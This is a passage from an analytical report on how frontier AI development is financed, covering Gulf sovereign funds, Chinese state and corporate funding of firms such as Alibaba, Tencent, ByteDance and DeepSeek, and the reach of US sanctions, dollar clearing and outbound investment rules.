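The consultancy Global SWF expects Gulf funds to invest $136 billion in 2026. *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war* (Martin, 2026) reports that nearly half of their investment has gone to the US. The funds invested $53.9 billion from January to June, according to Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year* (2026), so they would have to invest 52% more than that from July to December to meet the forecast.

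### Why financial rules do not bind them

A bank regulator can influence a bank because the bank owes most of its money to other people. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets and owes $90 billion to depositors and lenders. If its assets lose more than 10% of their value, it cannot repay everyone. A sovereign fund with $100 billion of assets and no debt would still have $90 billion after a 10% loss, and nobody could force it to sell anything. It has no depositors to protect, so no regulator sets a capital requirement for it.

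A Gulf sovereign fund also has a single owner, its government, and can keep an investment for as long as that government is willing to wait. A venture fund has to return money to its limited partners after about ten years, and a mutual fund has to pay investors who want to leave. PIF and Mubadala both put large sums into SoftBank's first Vision Fund, which launched in 2017 and lost heavily on the office company WeWork, and both continued to invest in technology.

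The funds rely on lenders to some extent. PIF, for example, sells bonds to international investors and would have less to spend if the bond market closed. But it could still invest its existing wealth, much as Amazon could still spend its operating cash flow.

### War, oil and spending at home

Gulf funds may be able to ignore financial regulators, but they can't ignore their governments' budgets. The US and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and the fighting has disrupted shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, which most of the region's oil exports normally pass through. Council on Foreign Relations' *The Gulf’s Guns-and-Butter Problem Could Ripple Across the Globe* puts the price of oil at about $95 a barrel in late November, up from $73 when the war began. At those prices, a country earns less than before if its export volume falls by more than

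1 − (73 ÷ 95) = 23%.

The war has therefore hurt some Gulf states far more than others. It has also added to their costs. The estimated cost of repairing the region's energy infrastructure was already more than $25 billion in April, according to Patterson's *Disappearing Gulf Capital*. *Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030 faces a costly war test* (Hancock, 2026) reports that a strike hit PIF's tower in Riyadh in November.

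So far the funds have kept investing. Warner and Martin (2026), in *Qatar’s wealth fund keeps spending as war slashes government revenue*, found that QIA kept investing while the war reduced the state's income. This is good evidence that a fund can draw on savings through a bad year, but weaker evidence that it could do so through a war lasting several years. Mills, Uppal and Maccioni reported for Reuters that at least one Gulf government had already begun to review how it uses its sovereign wealth.

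Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) is the clearest case of a Gulf fund shifting toward domestic investment. Its governor announced in April that international investments would fall from 30% to 20% of its portfolio. If the portfolio stayed at $925 billion, PIF would have about $93 billion less invested abroad. PIF was already reconsidering expensive projects such as the new city of Neom before the war, so the war may not be the main reason for the shift. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, by contrast, has $1.1 trillion and almost no domestic assets, according to AGSI's *The Domestic Considerations of Gulf Sovereign Wealth Funds*. Moving a tenth of that into AI would provide $110 billion, though the fund has shown no sign of planning to.

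### The outside money in MGX's fund

MGX has also begun to depend on outside investors. Its first fund closed in mid-2026 with $49 billion, $4 billion above its target. The investors included global pension funds and other large institutions as well as Gulf sovereign funds, according to *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026). *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (Nagraj, 2026) adds that interest came from North America, Asia and Europe.

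MGX has not published how much each group of investors contributed. If Western institutions supplied a third of the fund, about $16 billion would come from investors whose governments could restrict them. A US state could bar its pension fund from investing in the next MGX fund, just as it could bar it from investing in an American venture fund. MGX would then have to replace the money, probably from Abu Dhabi.

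The outside money could also give investors a way around a ban on buying shares in AI developers. Suppose a state imposes such a ban on its pension fund, and the pension fund commits $500 million to MGX, which buys Anthropic shares. To prevent this, the ban would have to cover shares held through other funds as well as shares the pension fund buys directly.

### Investment review and chip licenses

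Western governments have other ways to limit Gulf investors. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, can review any purchase that would give a foreign investor control of an American company. If the company makes critical technology, CFIUS can also review a smaller stake that comes with a board seat, access to secret technical information or a say in important decisions. The president can block the deal or order the investor to sell. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that the Biden administration had made a venture firm backed by the Saudi oil company Aramco sell its shares in Rain AI, a California chip startup.

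A fund that buys 1% of Anthropic on Nasdaq, with no special rights, generally falls outside these rules. CFIUS also has to identify a national security risk that comes from the investment itself. It could object that a Gulf investor might pass a developer's secrets to China, but not that the developer would use the money to build AI too quickly. Current policy also favors the investors. In February 2025, Trump ordered a faster review process for investment from allied countries.

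Chip export licenses give the US more influence, because the Gulf states want their own data centers and Nvidia makes the best chips for them. During the Biden administration, G42 agreed to sell its stakes in Chinese technology companies and remove Huawei chips from its data centers. Microsoft then signed a $1.5 billion deal with the UAE. But Phenomenal World notes that G42's stake in ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, went to Lunate, another investment firm connected to Sheikh Tahnoon, so the threat of losing access to chips changed G42's holdings more than Abu Dhabi's.

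In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 units and also approved tens of thousands for G42. HUMAIN has an agreement to buy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, so it will need further licenses for any beyond the limit that it wants to install at home. (It plans to put some of them in American data centers, which need no export license.)

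The US government could make these licenses depend on where the Gulf funds invest. For example, it could refuse chips to HUMAIN unless PIF stopped buying shares in frontier developers. But the US has been asking the Gulf to invest more, and China would readily sell the Gulf its own technology instead. The US could also freeze the funds' dollar assets, which make up much of their holdings, but that would be an extreme step against an ally.

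### Anthropic's change of policy

A developer can also refuse Gulf money. Anthropic at first ruled out Gulf investment on national security and moral grounds, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). But in 2024 Abu Dhabi's Mubadala acquired a stake by buying most of the Anthropic shares that FTX's bankruptcy estate sold for $884 million. The payment went to FTX's estate, not to Anthropic.

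Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the change of policy in a July 2025 memo to staff, which Wired obtained. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and argued that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. He accepted that the investment would probably enrich dictators and called this a real downside. But he thought a company could hardly operate if it insisted that no bad person ever benefit from its success. Competitors were already taking Gulf money, and Anthropic had failed to prevent that. Amodei wanted investors who would have no control over the company, and he still opposed building large training clusters in the region.

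QIA joined Anthropic's $13 billion round two months later. Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports that QIA invested again in May 2026.

Amodei's argument suggests that voluntary refusal is a weak restraint when only one developer practices it, because that developer gives up money its competitors can still take. A law covering every US developer would remove that disadvantage against domestic competitors but not foreign ones. Since the IPO, Anthropic has also had much less say over who owns its shares.

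### Could Gulf money replace Western finance?

The answer depends on what Gulf money would have to replace. The table compares three amounts from 2026 with two measures of Gulf money. The larger measure assumes that the funds put the full $136 billion forecast for 2026 into AI. The smaller is $39 billion a year, which combines the $22.9 billion that Mubadala, Kuwait and QIA put into AI and digital technology in 2025 with a third of MGX's fund, on the guess that MGX spends it over three years.

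| Money to replace | Amount | Covered by $136 billion | Covered by $39 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's May 2026 round, without the hyperscalers' part | $50 billion | All | 78% |
| Hyperscalers' 2026 capex beyond their operating cash flow | $130 billion | All | 30% |
| New debt for advanced computing, January to October 2026 | $680 billion | 20% | 6% |

Gulf funds could rescue one developer that lost its Western shareholders, but they could not replace the bond and loan markets. The funds together manage $4 trillion to $6 trillion and could sell other assets to raise more money, but private holdings are slow to sell, and Gulf governments may need the cash themselves.

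Gulf investors also rely on Western lenders. If a fund puts $10 billion into a data center company, the company can build $40 billion of data centers by borrowing another $30 billion, but only a quarter as much without the loans. MGX's purchase is an example, since Aligned has been considering as much as $50 billion of new debt.

The funds also care about price. OpenAI cut $10 billion from its planned private round, and Gulf funds apparently did not offer that money on OpenAI's terms, even though it was less than a tenth of what they invest in a year.

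### Could the Gulf support its own frontier developer?

Money is probably not the main obstacle for a Gulf developer, though the cost of staying near the frontier keeps rising. The UAE already has a university devoted to AI and a state institute that trains the Falcon models, and HUMAIN also trains models. But Phenomenal World reports that the region's AI companies are short of skilled staff despite offering very high pay. Data centers in the region are also exposed to attack. Iran bombed Amazon sites in the UAE and Bahrain during the war.

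Chips are a more basic problem, because a developer in Abu Dhabi would need American licenses to get the chips to expand. The US could therefore restrain it more easily than it could restrain Alphabet. The Gulf states also use Chinese and French technology to avoid depending on one supplier, but *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* concludes that this does not make them technologically independent.

Gulf money might do more for a developer that already exists outside the US. MGX plans to build up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity in France with the French state investment bank Bpifrance and the developer Mistral, which would get priority access. Based on Van Nieuwerburgh's cost figures, the full 3 gigawatts would cost about $123 billion, two and a half times MGX's fund. The partners would have to borrow much of that, probably some of it from European banks and insurers that European authorities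 regulate.

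## State and corporate finance in China

Gulf money has also helped a Chinese developer. In March 2026 Savvy Games, owned by Saudi Arabia's PIF, agreed to buy the game studio Moonton from ByteDance for more than $6 billion. ByteDance has been shedding other businesses to focus on AI, according to *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* (丁, 2026).

Most funding for Chinese AI comes from inside China. Technology companies spend their own earnings, the state invests through funds and lends through banks it owns, and developers sell shares in Hong Kong and Shanghai. In late 2026 a dollar was worth about 6.7 yuan (RMB).

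### The cash of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance

These three companies are China's closest equivalents to the hyperscalers. Each trains its own models and also rents computing to other companies.

| | Alibaba | Tencent | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex, third quarter of 2026 | RMB50.5 billion | RMB81.4 billion | Not public |
| Operating cash flow, same quarter | RMB15.7 billion | RMB2.6 billion | Not public |
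| Free cash flow, same quarter | −RMB34.5 billion | −RMB69.1 billion | Not public |
| Large sums raised in 2026 | About $10 billion of shares | About $4.7 billion of bonds | $29.6 billion bank loan |

Alibaba's operating cash flow covered 31% of its capex, about the same share as in the second quarter. 饶 (2026) reports in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* that chief executive Wu Yongming expects investment to peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028. Alibaba's share sale in August raised the equivalent of about RMB69 billion, enough to cover two quarters of losses at the latest rate.

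Tencent's operating cash flow looks alarming mainly because the company paid suppliers in advance for computing. 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026) works out that these prepayments came to RMB86 billion. Without them, Tencent would have had RMB88.6 billion of operating cash flow, more than the RMB65.1 billion it paid for capex that quarter, a figure that comes from 李 (2026), in *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？*. But the prepayments are also spending on computing. Counting them as investment gives

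88.6 ÷ (65.1 + 86.0) = 59%

as the share that Tencent covered from its own operations.

Tencent can afford its current spending for a while. Its results filing shows net cash of RMB58.2 billion at the end of June and net debt of RMB13.7 billion at the end of September. If another RMB69.1 billion of cash flowed out in each of the next four quarters, net debt would reach about RMB290 billion, still less than one year of adjusted EBITDA. Management expects spending to stay near its peak through 2027 and then probably fall, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*.

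ByteDance is private, so its figures come from leaks. Its net profit fell slightly to $20 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026) puts the net profit margin at 16.7%, down from 26% in 2023. ByteDance has discussed raising its 2026 capex to as much as $70 billion, more than double the 2025 figure, and possibly spending $100 billion on AI in 2027. Profit of about $40 billion a year would not cover that. (Its operating cash flow is probably higher than its profit, because depreciation reduces profit without using cash.)

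A Western lending rule has no more effect on these earnings than on Alphabet's advertising revenue. Beijing has more influence. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reports that ByteDance was shifting its budget toward Chinese chips, partly because the government had called for it.

### State funds and their headline sizes

China's third national chip fund, often called Big Fund III, started in May 2024 with registered capital of RMB344 billion, which shareholders have promised but can take years to pay. Six state-owned banks promised RMB114 billion of this and told their investors that they expected to pay within ten years. If all shareholders paid evenly over ten years, the fund would receive RMB34.4 billion a year, about two-thirds of what Alibaba spent on capex in one quarter. Most of the fund's money is meant for chip factories, equipment and materials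 rather than AI developers.

The national AI fund followed in January 2025 with RMB60 billion. Big Fund III committed nearly all of that, so adding the two funds together would count the same money twice.

Cities and provinces run guidance funds, in which a local government puts up part of the money and invites companies, banks and other investors to supply the rest. The research firm Zero2IPO counted 2,178 government guidance funds in China by the end of 2024, with a combined target of RMB12.8 trillion. Investors had committed RMB7.7 trillion, 60% of the target. The funds cover many industries besides AI.

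AI developers can receive far less than a fund's announced size. Suppose a city announces a RMB10 billion technology fund. Investors commit RMB6 billion and pay in RMB3 billion over three years. If a fifth of the money paid in goes to AI companies, they receive RMB600 million, or 6% of the announced amount.

State investment often comes with local conditions, such as opening an office or a data center in the city. In March 2025 the developer Zhipu raised more than RMB1 billion from investors that included Hangzhou state funds, and then smaller sums from state investors in Zhuhai and Chengdu. These investments mattered to Zhipu at the time, but together they came to less than 4% of Alibaba's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026.

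Corporate announcements, by contrast, can understate spending. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least RMB380 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. It spent RMB118 billion in two quarters of 2026, and at that rate it would spend the full RMB380 billion in about 19 months.

### How state lending works

The Communist Party and the central government decide which industries should receive credit, and publish those priorities in five-year plans and other policy documents. Banking regulators press banks to lend to those industries and assess how well they do so. The state controls the largest banks and the Party has a say in choosing their executives, so a banker who ignores a national priority may damage their career.

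The People's Bank of China, the central bank, makes some of this lending cheaper through relending. A commercial bank makes a qualifying loan, then borrows part of the money from the central bank at a low rate. In January 2026 the central bank raised the limit on its relending program for technology and equipment upgrades to RMB1.2 trillion and cut the rate to 1.25%.

Suppose that a bank lends RMB1 billion to a data-center owner, that the central bank refinances 60% of it and that the bank's other funding costs 1.7%. The average funding cost is

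0.60 × 1.25% + 0.40 × 1.7% = 1.43%.

The saving of 0.27 percentage points is worth only RMB2.7 million a year, so the official signal that the loan is welcome may affect the banker more than the subsidy does.

China also has three policy banks, which exist to carry out government programs and raise much of their money by selling bonds. In 2025 they put RMB500 billion into a program that gave starting capital to projects, including some in AI and other digital industries. The planning agency said the projects would cost about RMB7 trillion in total. Much of the money beyond the policy banks' RMB500 billion depended on later loans.

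In January 2025, Bank of China made the best-known pledge by a commercial bank, promising at least RMB1 trillion of financial support over five years to companies throughout the AI supply chain. That averages RMB200 billion a year, but it covers a wide range of financial services as well as loans. Even an unused credit line for a robot maker could count toward the total, so it is hard to tell from the pledge how much the bank will spend on frontier training.

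State banks are also poorly suited to funding a young developer directly because, like other banks, they prefer borrowers with collateral or steady income. A telecom company that builds a data center has both, so state credit is more likely to reach a developer through the companies that supply its computing.

A US or European capital rule has no direct effect on a loan that Bank of China makes in Beijing. Chinese regulators apply their own version of the Basel standards, and the Chinese state can supply more capital if a bank runs short. In 2025 the finance ministry put RMB165 billion into Bank of China. At a 10% capital requirement, that could support RMB1.65 trillion of ordinary corporate loans, more than the whole AI pledge. US regulators supervise Chinese banks' US branches, but a Chinese borrower does not need those branches for a yuan loan.

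### Share sales in Hong Kong and Shanghai

Zhipu and MiniMax, another developer, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Together they raised about $1.2 billion, little more than 1% of what Anthropic raised in its IPO. By mid-June, investors valued Zhipu at $95 billion and MiniMax at $17.7 billion, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026).

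A high share price makes it easier for a company to raise more money. By September Zhipu was selling $5 billion of shares and convertible bonds, which investors can later exchange for shares. At Zhipu's June value, that would have diluted existing shareholders by about 5%. The $5 billion is the amount Zhipu announced it wanted, and it may have received less.

The Shanghai stock exchange has so far been more useful to chip companies. Moore Threads, which designs AI chips, raised RMB8 billion there in December 2025. Foreigners can buy many Shanghai shares through a link with the Hong Kong exchange, but mainland investors dominate the market.

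The SEC does not review these listings. Hong Kong has its own securities regulator and exchange. A mainland company must also file its plans with China's securities regulator, which can block a foreign or Hong Kong listing it considers a threat to national security. Beijing therefore has more power to block a share sale by a mainland company than the SEC has to block one by Anthropic.

### DeepSeek after its hedge fund

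The developer DeepSeek needed no outside investors for almost three years. Liang Wenfeng, who had made his fortune with the hedge fund firm High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek in 2023. Dina (2026), *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, reports that High-Flyer funded DeepSeek entirely from its own balance sheet until 2026. High-Flyer had also bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the US restricted their export in 2022.

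A rule on banks or venture funds would have had almost no effect on DeepSeek in this period. China's securities regulator could have affected DeepSeek indirectly, because it governs hedge funds. The regulator tightened the rules on computerized trading in 2024, but over the following months DeepSeek still released the models that made it famous.

DeepSeek then began to need far more money. In June 2026 it raised about RMB50 billion at a valuation of about RMB400 billion. Liang supplied RMB20 billion himself, while Tencent was considering RMB10 billion and the battery maker CATL RMB5 billion. Liang was the largest investor, which helped him keep control, although earlier reports had suggested that the national chip fund would lead the round.

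A second round followed in October. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* describes registration records that do not give the amount, but earlier reports put it at RMB105.5 billion. The records support that number. The new investors' vehicle holds 17.3% of DeepSeek, which was worth RMB615.5 billion after the round, so the stake was worth

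17.3% × RMB615.5 billion = RMB106 billion.

State investors had a real but limited part in DeepSeek's funding. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that they included some of the most powerful state-backed institutions in China. China Mobile and a company under Citic Securities, both state-controlled, each supplied about 7.7% of the money, for a combined RMB16 billion. China Telecom also took part, so the state's total share was higher. Tencent and CATL-backed funds were the largest contributors, at about 9.6% each.

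The two rounds raised about RMB155 billion in five months. A hedge fund firm managing RMB70 billion and charging 1% a year plus a fifth of profits would earn RMB3.5 billion in a year when its funds gained 20%. It would need about 44 such years to earn what the two rounds raised. DeepSeek's early history therefore strongly suggests that a strong developer can start without outside finance, but it gives little reason to think one can stay near the frontier that way.

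### Where Western capital still enters

The largest recent opening for financial pressure is a bank loan. In September 2026 ByteDance was close to signing a $29.6 billion loan coordinated by Citigroup and JPMorgan. *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year* (Dina, 2026) reports that ByteDance would pay 0.68 percentage points above SOFR, down from 0.85 on its previous offshore loan. ByteDance had first asked for $20 billion, so it could have lost nearly a third of the final amount and still met its original goal.

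The table lists the large offshore sums that the Chinese companies covered here raised or sought in 2026.

| Borrower or seller | Form | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Dollar loan | $29.6 billion |
| Alibaba | Hong Kong shares | About $10.2 billion |
| Zhipu | Shares and convertible bonds | $5 billion |
| Tencent | Dollar and offshore yuan bonds | About $4.7 billion |
| Kuaishou, a video company | Dollar and offshore yuan bonds | About $2 billion |
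| Zhipu and MiniMax | Hong Kong IPOs | About $1.2 billion |

The total is about $53 billion, but an unknown part came from Chinese and other Asian investors. If Western banks and funds supplied between a third and two-thirds, closing these channels would have removed $18 billion to $35 billion. That is 13% to 25% of the roughly $138 billion that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance together spend a year. The spending estimate extends Alibaba's last two quarters and Tencent's first three to a full year and accepts ByteDance's figure of $70 billion. The percentages are a rough upper range for the effect on AI, because Tencent meant to use some of its bond money to refinance old debt, and ByteDance's loan is for general corporate purposes.

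Chinese lenders could replace much of any lost dollar funding, though perhaps not in dollars. Alibaba plans to spend about 60% of the proceeds from its share sale on expanding its computing infrastructure around the world. China limits how much money companies can move abroad, so losing dollar funding might affect their data centers in other countries more than those in China.

Foreign shareholders own far more than $53 billion of these companies, but restrictions can no longer reach most of that money. ByteDance says global institutional investors own about 60% of it, and the Dutch group Prosus is Tencent's largest shareholder. Index funds, which buy every company on a list in proportion to its size, hold Alibaba and Tencent because both are among the largest companies in emerging-market indexes. Forcing an index fund to sell its Tencent shares would take no cash from Tencent.

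A forced sale could still lower the share price and make the next share sale more expensive. Alibaba sold 710 million shares at HK$112.70 each in August. At a price 20% lower, it would have had to sell about 178 million more shares, less than 1% of the company, to raise the same amount. Investors placed enough orders to cover the August sale within an hour, so Alibaba probably had some choice of buyers. The US already restricts some American investment in Chinese AI, and wider limits would most affect companies that have yet to raise most of their money.

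### Chips, venture money and the state

Many people who follow Chinese AI think the main obstacle is a shortage of advanced chips. The 2026 figures strongly support that view, because they suggest that ByteDance and DeepSeek are not short of money. ByteDance borrowed nearly three times as much as in 2024, at a lower margin, and DeepSeek raised about twice the RMB50 billion it initially sought in its second round.

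Alibaba may cut its long-term plans for reasons unrelated to lenders. Wu said in November that changes in computing policy around the world could reduce both its target for computing capacity and its total investment. He expects new export controls on computing to affect Alibaba's products in 2027, and forecasts cloud revenue growth of 30% to 45%, down from 53% in the latest quarter.

Spending totals can also hide the shortage. Alibaba's capex rose 60% in a year, partly because chip components became more expensive. If prices rose 20%, the higher spending would have bought only 33% more equipment (1.60 ÷ 1.20 = 1.33). Tencent's huge prepayments suggest it was willing to pay early to secure computing, although they may also have earned it better terms.

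The case that money also matters is strongest for independent developers. China's private venture market shrank after 2021, as Beijing tightened its control of internet companies and American investors pulled back. DeepSeek's October round was the largest venture financing for a Chinese AI company, but at about $16 billion it was only 13% the size of OpenAI's March round. Its biggest outside backers were technology, battery and telecom companies. A developer without DeepSeek's reputation might have to rely on a city fund that prioritizes local jobs over frontier research.

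Even the largest companies face some financial pressure. Alibaba's AI labs and applications lost RMB10.5 billion in the third quarter before interest, tax and some other costs, three times as much as a year earlier. New AI products reduced Tencent's adjusted operating profit by about RMB15.2 billion. Both companies have told investors they expect their finances to improve by 2028. A weaker economy or share price could make them cut spending before then.

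Chips seem to limit Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance more than money does, and the same is probably true of DeepSeek since its two funding rounds. Smaller developers may be short of both. State money could ease the chip shortage, because Big Fund III pays for the factories and equipment that Chinese chipmakers need. But that takes years, and a well-funded factory can still lack the machines to make the best chips. Alibaba is counting on its own chip unit, T-Head, whose next AI chip is due in early 2027, with supply growing through 2028.

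## Dollar payments, sanctions and limits on investment abroad

ByteDance's $29.6 billion loan is in dollars, so the US could block payments on it through dollar clearing, most of which takes place in New York.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose that a Chinese developer called Cedar rents chips from a data-center company in Malaysia for $20 million a month. Each payment goes as follows:

1. Cedar tells its bank in Shanghai to pay, and the bank takes $20 million from Cedar's dollar account.
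2. The Shanghai bank keeps its own dollars at a correspondent bank in New York, which makes payments on behalf of banks abroad. It sends the correspondent an instruction, usually through the messaging network Swift.
3. The correspondent checks the names against US sanctions lists. It then takes $20 million from the Shanghai bank's account and pays the Malaysian bank's correspondent, also in New York.
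4. The second correspondent adds $20 million to the Malaysian bank's account.
5. The Malaysian bank credits the data-center company.

The instruction for a dollar payment travels separately from the money, as US bank examiners explain in FFIEC's *Risks Associated with Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*. Swift carries only the instruction. The money moves over Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs, or over CHIPS, a private network. *The Dollar's Dominance* (Schenk, 2026) traces CHIPS to 1970, when London's growing trade in offshore dollars had created a bottleneck at the New York correspondent banks. CHIPS had 42 participants in 2025 and handled about $2 trillion a day (The Clearing House, *CHIPS Network Volume and Value Statistics*, 2026).

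The payment comes under US jurisdiction at the third step. Both correspondent banks must obey US sanctions, even if they are branches of foreign banks. If the Treasury had put Cedar on its main sanctions list, the first correspondent would have to freeze the $20 million instead of sending it back.

The Shanghai bank could try leaving Cedar's name out of the instruction, but that would break US law too. The *Tri-Seal Compliance Note* (2024), from the Departments of Commerce, the Treasury and Justice, explains that a foreign company may not cause an American bank to violate sanctions, even if the bank does not know it is doing so. Toll, an Australian freight company, agreed in 2022 to pay $6.1 million over 2,958 apparent violations, or about $2,100 each.

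Some dollar payments settle outside New York. Hong Kong, for example, has a local dollar clearing system with HSBC as the settlement bank. But HSBC also has a large US business, which gives it a strong reason to follow the same sanctions lists.

### Why foreign banks obey

From 2004 to 2012, the French bank BNP Paribas moved more than $8.8 billion through the US financial system for sanctioned customers in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. It pleaded guilty in 2014, forfeited $8.83 billion and was fined $140 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Sentenced for Conspiring to Violate the International Emergency Economic Powers*. The bank therefore paid about a dollar for every dollar it had moved. If it had earned fees of 0.1%, or $8.8 million, the penalty was about 1,000 times what it made, and a 1% chance of getting caught would have made the expected penalty about ten times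 the fees.

New York's bank regulator also made BNP Paribas part ways with 13 employees and suspend some of its dollar clearing for a year. The suspension focused on oil, gas and commodity finance, according to BNP Paribas (2014), and DW reports that it was one of the conditions for keeping the bank's license. A large bank can survive a fine of this size, but losing all access to dollar clearing would be much worse because customers who trade in dollars would have to go elsewhere.

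### What each tool blocks

The US has several ways to restrict money for a foreign AI company, some much stronger than others. The table also includes the Entity List, which controls exports, though people often call it a sanction.

| Tool | What it restricts | What it leaves open | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full blocking sanctions | Nearly all dealings with Americans; freezes assets under US control | Yuan payments through banks with no US business | In force under many separate programs |
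| Secondary sanctions | Foreign banks and companies that deal with a target | Banks with nothing to lose in the US | Available under some programs, such as the one for Iran |
| List of Chinese military companies | American purchases of a company's publicly traded shares and bonds | Payments, ordinary loans, foreign investors | In force since 2021 |
| Outbound investment rule | Some American private investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing | Most listed shares, ordinary loans | In force since January 2025 |
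| Replacement outbound rule | Investment in any Chinese AI developer, with exceptions | Most listed shares | Proposed in October 2026 |
| Entity List | Exports of American goods, software and technology without a license | Investment and payments | In force |

Secondary sanctions reach furthest because they can apply to transactions with no American participant. In April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that two Chinese banks had received warning letters. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Says Chinese Banks Warned About Iran Sanctions Risk* (2026), the Treasury was prepared to sanction the banks if it could prove that Iranian money was passing through their accounts.

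The 2025 outbound rule is much narrower. It bans American investment in a Chinese developer if the developer's AI is for certain uses, such as military ones, or if training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each completing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that threshold in

10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

At least one important model fell below the threshold. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, used about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Unless another part of the ban applied, an American fund could have bought shares in DeepSeek as long as it notified the Treasury.

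Congress gave the program a firmer legal basis in December 2025 with the COINS Act. The Treasury's proposed rule to carry out the act drops the computing threshold. It would ban investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, which it calls a "super intelligence system", according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). Comments were due on December 7, 2026, and the law requires a final rule by March 13, 2027. Steptoe notes that the 2025 rule stays in force until then. The law expires after seven years unless Congress renews it, according to *COINS Act* (2026).

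Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) finds that the proposal is also meant to cover Chinese companies that move abroad. The Treasury had struggled to justify its review of an American fund's investment in Manus, a Chinese startup that had relocated to Singapore. Under the proposal, a company could count as Chinese if its main business activities are in China or if a Chinese citizen can direct its management, wherever it is headquartered.

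But the proposal still excludes many financial investments, including stock purchases, according to Wiseman and Tang's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026). So Americans could probably keep buying Alibaba's shares on an exchange. Enforcement may also be limited. The Treasury received only about 100 notifications in the program's first 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). Congress authorized up to $150 million for the program, but Skadden's *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) reports that the Treasury requested less than $10 million, with seven new staff.

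### How listed companies fared

The Hong Kong IPO of SenseTime, a Chinese AI company known for facial recognition, comes closest to a clean test of the securities ban. The US added SenseTime to its list of Chinese military companies in December 2021, just as the company was about to price the shares. SenseTime postponed the sale, excluded American investors and completed the IPO before the end of the month. The shares sold at HK$3.85, the bottom of a range that went up to HK$3.99, so SenseTime raised at most 3.5% less than it had hoped. State-backed Chinese investors bought many of the shares.

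In June 2024, SenseTime sold new shares at HK$1.20, less than a third of its IPO price. The ban may have lowered the price by shrinking the pool of buyers, but SenseTime was also losing money, and local governments were spending less on its surveillance software.

The ban also stops Americans from buying shares in China Mobile and China Telecom, but both companies still had enough money to invest in DeepSeek, a frontier developer, and did so in October 2026.

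Huawei suffered far more, but mainly from export controls. The US put it on the Entity List in 2019 and in 2020 extended the controls to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology or equipment. Huawei lost its chip supplier, which nearly ended its business in advanced phones. Its revenue fell 29% in 2021, to RMB637 billion, partly because it had sold its Honor phone business. Losing American investors mattered little because Huawei is privately owned and had large earnings. By 2024 its revenue had recovered to RMB862 billion, 3% below the 2020 peak, and it had become China's leading designer of AI chips.

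The US had to enforce the export rule against suppliers. Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, kept selling to Huawei after its two main competitors stopped, and paid a $300 million penalty in 2023. The US did not need a payment restriction because it could punish the seller directly.

The United States added Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025. Zhipu raised money from state investors two months later, released new models that summer and went public in Hong Kong a year after it was added to the list. The Entity List does not forbid investment, so Zhipu's fundraising shows only that investors were willing to overlook its difficulty in buying American chips. Moore Threads, which was added to the list in 2023, later went public in Shanghai. Export controls may even have helped it by removing some of its foreign competition.

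Developers without American investors have also kept making progress. Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, 18 months after the outbound rule took effect. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint British and American government test in which K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The rule clearly did not stop Moonshot from competing, though K3 might have been better or released earlier with American money.

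*U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies* (Weinstein and Luong, 2023) helps explain why these restrictions have had limited effects. It used commercial deal records to count investments from 2015 to 2021. American investors took part in 401 of 2,299 deals, or 17%. Those 401 deals raised $40.2 billion, 37% of all the money in the data. That total includes money from other investors, which the records do not separate out, so the American share was below 37%, perhaps far below. It had also shrunk by the time the 2025 rule took effect.

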